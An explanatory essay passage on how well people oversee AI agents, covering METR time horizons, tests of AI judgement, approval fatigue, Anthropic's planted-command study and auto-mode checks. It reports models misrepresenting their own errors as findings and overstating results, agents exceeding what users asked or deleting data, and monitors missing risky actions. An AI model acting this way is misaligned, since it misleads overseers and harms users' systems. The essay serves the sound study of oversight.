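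Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should study the complex ones directly. Their objection is a good reason not to use the results to calculate how much a particular manager will miss, but a weaker reason to ignore the direction of the results, which agrees with the cockpit studies.

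A more obvious objection to Bainbridge is that flying has become far safer as cockpits have become more automated. Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, made this point in a comment quoted by Airport Technology when he announced the Asiana findings, but he added that the human must still be the boss. Engines, training, weather forecasts and collision warnings improved over the same decades, so the fall in accidents does not show how much automation contributed. It probably contributed a lot, since computers don't get tired and can follow a route very precisely.

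Automation can prevent many accidents and still leave its supervisor unprepared to step in when it fails. A good safety record is therefore a strong argument for delegating to a reliable machine, but much weaker evidence of how well a person will do so. Bainbridge did not argue that automation makes the average flight more dangerous.

AI agents also fail far more often than autopilots. That may keep their supervisors more alert and give them more practice, but it leaves more errors for them to catch.

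### What this means for a person who keeps only the strategy

The Air Inter captain chose a sensible runway and a sensible descent, and the autopilot followed the settings on the panel. A person who makes only the strategic decisions can have the same problem when a setting changes what a sound instruction does.

For the boiler company's agent, that setting might be the database it is connected to. Suppose the agent works on a test copy in the first week and on the real records in the second. The instruction "merge the duplicate customers" is harmless on the test copy, but its effects may be permanent on the real records. A manager who sees the same request in both weeks could easily approve it without thinking about the difference. The request should show the name of the database as prominently as the action, along with the number of customers affected and whether the company can restore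 them. A manager who expects a few hundred duplicates and sees 40,000 can then tell that something is wrong, even without knowing the cause.

The manager has much more time to catch a mistake than the pilots did. The Air Inter crew had less than a minute, while the boiler company has until it deletes the old records. But time only helps if somebody looks at the right thing. A manager who watches the progress bar and the budget is doing what the 747 pilots did with speed and altitude, since both figures could look fine while the agent merges fathers' records with their sons'.

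The manager is also an unreliable backup. Taking over a half-finished migration means working out which records have moved, what the agent was about to do and which of its reports are wrong. This takes skills much like those Casner's pilots had lost, and the manager may never have had them. Casner and colleagues suggest either practising such skills or following the automation more actively, but they question whether people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails. A company could instead ask a database engineer to rehearse restoring the old system before the agent starts. If nobody can restore it, the company has no human backup, even if its plan names one.

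How closely the manager checks will depend on trust, and people can trust a machine unevenly. The Air Inter captain was wary of the A320 and had put off moving to it for as long as he could. Yet the Ministry of Transport and Tourism commission thought he may have had complete confidence in its basic autopilot modes, because they resembled those on aircraft he already knew. Similarly, a manager might read every line of the vendor's contract but approve the "data cleaning" without checking it, because they have cleaned up plenty of spreadsheets before.

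## How long a task can AI agents complete, and how good is their judgement?

How closely a manager needs to check an agent depends on how often it fails and at what kind of work. The best agents can now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person about a week. They do much worse at planning an experiment or designing a chart, where a person has to judge whether the result is any good. Agents' success seems to depend more on how easily somebody can check the result than on whether the work is tactical or strategic, so this gap may not support leaving tactics to machines and strategy to people.

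### How METR measures the length of a task

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon, its measure of difficulty in human working time, in March 2025.

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with complete instructions and a program that scores the result. The easiest are things like looking up a fact. A task of several hours might involve debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour maths problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them and finish in an hour.

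Professionals with about five years of relevant experience then attempt the tasks while METR times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to very slow ones. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.

The agent attempts every task several times, and the program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time $t$, the curve gives the agent's probability of success as

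$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

$h$ is the 50% time horizon, because the probability is one half when $t = h$. The exponent $\beta$ determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The probability forms an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of $t$. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

METR calculated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. So someone who wants this agent to succeed four times out of five, rather than half the time, has to give it tasks about a tenth as long.

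Among tasks at an agent's 50% horizon, the chance of success varies widely from task to task. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who can tell which tasks suit the agent will therefore get much better results than the average.

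### What the time horizon leaves out

The time horizon doesn't measure an agent's speed, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The boiler company gave its agent a two-week deadline to move the customer records. To place the migration on METR's scale, the company would instead have to estimate how long a competent freelancer who had never seen its databases would need.

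The freelancer is the right comparison because METR's tasks need very little background knowledge. A long-serving employee might finish the migration faster and would know which old records the engineers use. So an agent with a 40-hour horizon can't necessarily replace 40 hours of that employee's work.

METR's tasks are also less messy than most jobs. METR scores each task on 16 factors that make work "messy", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the average score is 3.2 and that no task scores above 8. In METR's original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

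### How fast the time horizon is growing

The table shows METR's estimates from early 2026, with the range of values consistent with its data. The first four rows come from METR's announcement of a larger set of 228 tasks. The range for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
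| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR's later estimate of the same GPT-5 model's time horizon was 55% higher than its first because METR had changed the tasks and the software that runs them.

The range for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. In May 2026 it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. An update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that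 take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months.

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. Even specialists have underestimated this growth. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

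### Does every minute carry the same risk?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model of success in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that in every minute of a task, the agent runs the same small risk of making a mistake it can't recover from. The probability of finishing then halves with each additional $h$ of task length, just as a radioactive substance decays:

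$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is the task length $t$ at which $2^{-t/h} = 0.8$, so $t = h \log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.32h$. The model has no adjustable slope, so anyone can test this prediction against METR's figures. For GPT-5, the table uses METR's original pair of horizons, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

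| Model | METR's 50% horizon | 80% horizon with constant risk | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 3 hours 50 minutes | just over 1 hour |

Both agents fail at short tasks more often than a constant risk of failure predicts, but METR's curve gives them a better chance on long ones. For a task of about nine hours, four times GPT-5's original horizon, the chance of success is 6% under a constant risk and 24% on METR's curve.

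A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in risk. GPT-5's record suggests this, since it always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others. When a set mixes easy and hard tasks, some short tasks fail because they are hard, and some long ones succeed because they are easy. Ord's model could still be roughly right for a single task with a known risk.

However, METR's 80% horizons are too unreliable to settle this. METR notes that they are not independent of the 50% horizons, because both come from one curve with two adjustable parameters. A few failures at very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. This brings the ratio between them much closer to Ord's 0.32. *Human vs Machine Mathematical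 Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) notes that METR's curve is more flexible than exponential decay but needs an extra parameter for every model.

The choice of curve matters most to people who need high reliability. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the 99% horizon is about 35 minutes under the constant-risk model and less than 10 minutes under METR's curve, if the slope is the same as GPT-5's. A manager about to let an agent delete the only copy of 300,000 customer records would want better odds than 99%, and couldn't tell from either curve how short a task would have to be to provide them.

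### How far can the figures be trusted?

To fit its curve, METR assumes that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They found that tasks which take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks which take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

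The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. In the version from early 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November update are estimates. METR's analysis suggests that four out of five such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, because leaving out failures makes a task look quicker than it is.

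A handful of tasks can also change a result. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from about 12 hours to just over 7 when the tasks METR has published are excluded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

The rapid growth is well supported, but any single horizon estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The growth may not continue at the same pace. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to the data equally well, and their forecasts differ greatly.

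Horizons may be far shorter on ordinary work, which is a bigger problem for a manager. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. These ratios are rough, because Naam relied on extrapolations from a separate index of AI capabilities. Staff may also give AI the problems they are stuck on. But only a very large error would explain a difference of this size, and OpenAI says its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

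### Tests of judgement

METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement and that no program can score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers decided whether they could use them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. They rated the best recent work, including Claude Opus 5.5's, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

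Models did worse than people at another task, scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) also used a set of rated conceptual arguments to test Opus 5.5 before its release. Few tasks of this kind exist, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in them to remain hard to establish. Still, the improvement in one year is too large to assume that models will stay bad at designing evaluations.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It scored each result against a list of requirements it would expect an employee to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

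While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the conclusion would have been misled about those abilities and might have planned further research around the error.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work, though some of the open-ended tasks were fairly simple. In one, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model included so much information that the graphic was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a simple chart. Epoch had already removed a more basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong,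 2026) tested six models, including the two newest, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

Two studies tested agents on research tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers the original authors had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

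Running a business tests judgement over a longer period. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision is easy, but mistakes add up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck on an irrelevant problem, and models rarely recovered from these failures. Models have improved greatly since then, so the failure rates are out of date. The test is still a useful example of work whose results are easy to measure but arrive long after the decisions that caused them.

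In international crises, it is harder to tell how many of a model's choices are mistakes, because nobody can replay a real crisis to see what a different choice would have led to. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. The models showed tactical skill, trying to deceive one another and reasoning about what their opponents believed. But none of them ever chose to accommodate an opponent or withdraw, even under severe pressure, and the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop them from escalating.

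### Is the gap about strategy or about checking?

AI's recent record in mathematics is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is good at tactics and bad at strategy, which these results might suggest. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Solving a problem that defeated mathematicians for decades requires good decisions about which approach to pursue. Similarly, Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) notes that the counterexample, also found with AI, is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

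Results in mathematics show that AI can plan long, difficult work when a computer can check the result. But proving a stated conjecture is still tactical in one sense, because a person has already set the goal, so it can't show whether AI chooses goals well.

Failures also matter less when answers are easy to check. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. That is an excellent result in mathematics, where OpenAI can discard the failures. A company that used a model with the same success rate to choose a database vendor would sign the first contract it recommended, with no way of knowing whether that recommendation was among the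 9%.

Two of the tests help separate strategy from checking, because in them the goal was fixed or the result was measurable.

| Work | Was the goal fixed? | How can somebody check the result? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | Yes | A program scores it at once | Success at tasks of about a week |
| Famous conjectures | Yes | Mathematicians or a computer verify the proof | Several solved |
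| Epoch's graphic | Yes | A person has to look at it | Too cluttered to use |
| New training method | Yes | Experiments measure it, at some expense | 2–15% of the human gain |
| New evaluations for METR | Only in part | Researchers have to judge them | None useful |

The graphic is the clearest evidence against the strategic explanation. Someone else had chosen its message, style and purpose, and the model still executed it badly. The training method shows that a measurable result is not enough either. Each attempt took time and money, so the models could not try thousands of ideas and keep the best. That test used older models than the mathematical work did, which may explain part of the difference.

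Agents therefore seem to do best where checks are fast, easy to run and accurate. One reason is that companies can train a model by rewarding it for correct answers, which is much harder where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Another is that an agent can run the same checks while it works and correct its mistakes.

Strategic decisions usually lack such checks, so leaving those decisions to people is a reasonable rule of thumb. But this rule misses tactical work that is hard to check. For example, the boiler company's agent might write 300,000 letters telling customers about the new booking system. This work is tactical because the manager has already decided what the letters should achieve. But no test can show whether an elderly customer will find them confusing, so somebody should read a few before they go out.

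The rule can also leave too much to the manager. The choice of vendor is strategic, but the agent could load 1,000 sample records into three vendors' systems and measure how quickly and accurately each one handles them. That part of the decision is as easy to check as code. It is harder to check whether a vendor will still be in business in five years, and the manager won't get quick feedback on that either. METR and Epoch compared AI with trained specialists doing their own jobs, so their results are weak evidence about whether an ordinary manager would choose a vendor better than an agent would.

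## At which level do people oversee AI agents well?

In tests, people who use coding agents usually miss a dangerous action among many harmless ones. There is much weaker evidence that they oversee plans well. They reject plans far more often than single actions, but the best-known figures cover all plans and don't measure how often people reject bad ones.

### What Claude Code users approve

Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. It can also write a plan and wait for approval before it starts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action.

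Anthropic thinks the low figure is partly due to approval fatigue. Users face dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, nearly all probably harmless, so many people click through without reading. Others avoid the requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, many broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

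Other companies share Anthropic's concern about approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity considers it a core vulnerability, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it deliberately.

A low rejection rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject only 0.1% of requests. To find out whether people are reading the requests, somebody has to slip in one they should reject.

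### The planted command

Anthropic studied 1,053 paid professional testers as they worked on code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it.

The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 937, or 89%. The totals that Anthropic reports give this breakdown:

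| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows how often the testers caught what the software missed. Of the 116 dangerous commands the check allowed, they stopped six, or 5%.

The testers also did worse as requests piled up. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people, but it is consistent with approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) had simulated how reviewers of agents' actions tire and called for a study to measure the effect in real people. Anthropic's two figures roughly measure it.

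The testers had no stake in the code, which is the main reason to doubt that 13.6% applies elsewhere. A developer protecting a live database would probably read more carefully. But the planted command was clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often harder to see.

The automated check also does somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true figure could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto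 mode is arguably worse for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that scored at least 7 out of 10 for severity, such as deleting rows from a live database, counted as serious. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

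This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users at the time chose between auto and manual mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more dangerous work. But the gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, so work on live systems may not explain all of it.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 10 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 0.72 per 10,000 sessions compared with 0.63 in manual sessions.

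Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people use it more. That is a good reason to want someone else to repeat the experiment, though it doesn't suggest the figures are wrong. Even if they are right, the figures compare two ways of checking single actions and don't measure how well anyone reviews a plan.

### Do people catch bad plans?

A user might reject a plan because it contains a mistake, or because they prefer another approach, want more detail, or realise on reading it that they asked for the wrong thing. These are all useful reasons, but a person can be very good at saying what they want and still miss a flaw in the agent's plan for achieving it.

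The two rejection rates are also hard to compare because one plan can lead to many requests. If a plan leads to 16 requests and the user has an independent 3% chance of rejecting each one, the chance that they reject at least one is $1 - 0.97^{16}$, or about 39%. So a user could interrupt the work as often by rejecting requests as by rejecting plans.

A fair test would plant a serious flaw in a plan and count how many people notice it, as Anthropic did with commands. The closest independent work is *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four arrangements. These differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they were involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions when people supervised through a plan, but these people were not correspondingly better at correcting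 such actions once they were visible.

Planning therefore seems to prevent problems more than it helps people catch them. Part of the benefit may come from the agent working better with a plan to follow. Chen and colleagues found that having a pause button was not enough, because whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognise a risky moment as one that needed their judgement.

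A plan has a clear advantage over single requests because it shows the steps together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For instance, an agent might ask to read a password, then to write it into a file, then to publish the file, and even a perfectly alert user could approve each request in turn.

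The main weakness of a plan is that the agent may not follow it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers put a lot of effort into planning: they drafted plans with the agent, split large tasks into small ones that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the hardest piece of code themselves. One developer's agent made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere in the project, which taught the developer not to leave an agent alone.

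Yet several of the same developers relied heavily on the plan when they reviewed the finished work, and assumed that the agent had followed it. One said they looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between. The shortcut is reasonable because reading all the code takes far longer, but it fails in the situation that the first developer described.

The interviews date from mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at one large technology company. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it safer to skip the details. An agent has many more chances to depart from the plan on a two-week task.

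A plan can also be too general to reveal a mistake. Zhu and Cai note that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a command. The boiler company's manager would probably approve a plan to "merge duplicate customers" but object to one to "treat two customers with the same email address as one person", because families share addresses. The second plan is useful because it states a tactical detail, the email rule, in terms the manager understands.

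### Reviewing finished work

People could instead leave the agent alone and inspect the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who could program in Python. Each used a coding agent on six small tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained an error that the available automatic checks didn't detect. The researchers had warned everyone that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

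The participants fixed 28 of these 71 hidden errors, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they found the error. Skill in Python seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The study also tested whether an obvious failure makes people more careful. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, and 1 of 11 when one correct result came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that frequent failures may not keep an agent's supervisor alert for long.

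Feedback may work better. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice could explain some of the increase. Many managers never get such feedback on the errors they missed.

Success in the Python study ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the difficulty of the errors could easily explain the gap between 39% and the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped. The gap is therefore weak evidence that people review finished work better than single actions.

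Long tasks are harder to review than a single Python function. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents ran for anything from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. Most needed at least an hour to make sense of a run, and some needed more than two. All had trouble working out what the agent had decided and why.

Suh and colleagues give the example of a researcher who returns in the morning to find that an agent has processed more than 120 papers, run 46 experiments and written 166 reports. It has also cut the number of model families under study from six to two and chosen a scoring rule that discards partly correct answers. The researcher can ask about either choice only after learning that the agent made it, so a summary helps only if it mentions such choices.

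The software Atlas shows an agent's run as a branching tree of the options it chose and those it set aside, and links each result to the decisions behind it. Fourteen researchers compared Atlas with an ordinary chat window and list of files. They reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and took less effort.

Those are the participants' own ratings, and better ratings don't necessarily mean better oversight. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested a new way of displaying an agent's actions in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. A company choosing a tool for supervising agents should therefore test it on work that contains known errors, as well as asking staff whether they like it.

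### Can software pick out the decisions that need a person?

Supervisors would not have to choose between reviewing plans, actions and finished work if software could pick out the few decisions at any level that deserve attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can do this.

One part uses 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to a decision the agent had made. In one example, the agent's cleanup code could delete saved data that the user wanted to keep. The model under test is given only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision the user should have checked. Two other models score its answer from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the right one.

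The best of eight models scored 0.52, even with software that organised the evidence for it. The models did worse on longer sessions, where a supervisor most needs help. Working from the original record of the session, three of the models found at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest sessions but only 42% of the longest.

The tests did not include the newest models, which may do better. The benchmark probably also overstates how well the models do, because it contains only decisions that a user noticed. If an agent merged two customers and nobody realised, the session would not count as a case the models should find.

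For now, neither people nor models can reliably pick out the important decisions in a long record. This is a reason to settle as many of them as possible in the plan, which is much shorter. Planning can't settle decisions that arise only once the work is under way.

### What experienced users do

People change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Citing figures Anthropic published in February 2026, The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

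One interpretation is that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring the work, which may suit them better. But a user who is asked to approve every action can refuse the next request instead of interrupting, so interruptions would rise when people switch off approvals, even if they paid no more attention than before. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, adds that Claude Code required approval for each action by default, so part of the change may be people adjusting the settings to their preferences. People who disliked the product also probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

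People can give an agent more freedom without being careless. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions, each instruction from an expert in the task led to about 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice. When sessions ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices'. Experts may be able to delegate more because they can describe the work precisely and recognise when it has gone wrong.

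Developers differ in how closely they oversee agents. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, while 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. In interviews for the same study, people tended to oversee the agent less closely as they became more confident in it. This is sensible if their confidence matches the agent's reliability, but the Python study gives some reason to doubt that it does.

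### Does using agents make people worse at overseeing them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), two of whom had previously argued against developing fully autonomous agents, argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that delegation weakens oversight. Overseeing an agent, they say, takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work, and people lose all three when they stop doing the work themselves. Airline pilots lost skills in a similar way. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* also felt that their coding was getting rusty because AI now wrote all of it.

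They fear that training will make this worse. Companies often use people's approval to train and evaluate models, and a tired supervisor approves whatever sounds fluent and confident. If a company treats those approvals as evidence of good work, its models will learn to write summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and supervisors will then check even less. This would be especially bad for people who oversee agents through plans. If these supervisors began to reject fewer plans, the plans might have improved or just become more persuasive.

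Much of the evidence for lasting damage comes from other settings. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. That is weak evidence about whether a manager will miss a bad migration plan after a year of supervising agents. None of the studies of agents described above tracked the same supervisors long enough to find out. It is therefore plausible but unproven that supervisors lose their skills. The evidence that they tire within a session is much stronger.

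Some people object that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user must keep track of a whole plan while the agent acts. The Python study gives this reply some support, since people who often delegated to agents found no more errors than people who seldom did.

Anthropic's case for auto mode suggests a stronger reply, which is that people have more attention left for plans if software checks the routine actions. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since their remedies include automatic checks of anything that doesn't need judgement. They also suggest that people review related actions in batches, write down their own view before they see the agent's, take breaks, and regularly do some of the work without AI. People learn almost nothing from clicking "approve" a hundred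 times, so they would probably lose little skill if agents stopped asking them to approve single actions.

It is less clear that people would use the attention they save to review plans. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. Companies may also use the time to start more tasks. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes. If the same people review them in the same number of hours, each pull request gets about 20% less time.

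Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) makes a related complaint that companies treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to do the job. A manager with ten minutes to approve a two-week plan is in that position, even if they get few requests afterwards.

A company can test whether its managers are really reading the plans. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could misuse the results to judge staff. Before the agent touches the real records, the boiler company could give the manager one test plan that deletes the old database before anyone has tested the backup. If the manager approves it, somebody else should review the real plan too.

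## How do delegated steps come to decide the strategy?

A manager who approves a plan without understanding it has the right to decide but little control over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board. But top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

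When people delegate to an AI agent, real authority can pass to the agent while formal authority stays with the person. This can happen without anyone intending it, so a rule that reserves strategy for people can fail even if everyone follows it.

### Aghion and Tirole's model

In the model, a principal (the boss) hires an agent (a human subordinate) to find a project. At first the possible projects all look the same. Each would bring the principal some profit and the agent some private benefit, such as perks, experience or an easier job. Some would be very bad for the principal or the agent, so neither would choose one without knowing more.

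Both then investigate. The principal has probability $E$ of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability $e$. Each can raise their own probability by working harder. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project, whatever the agent suggests. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because it is better on average than doing nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens.

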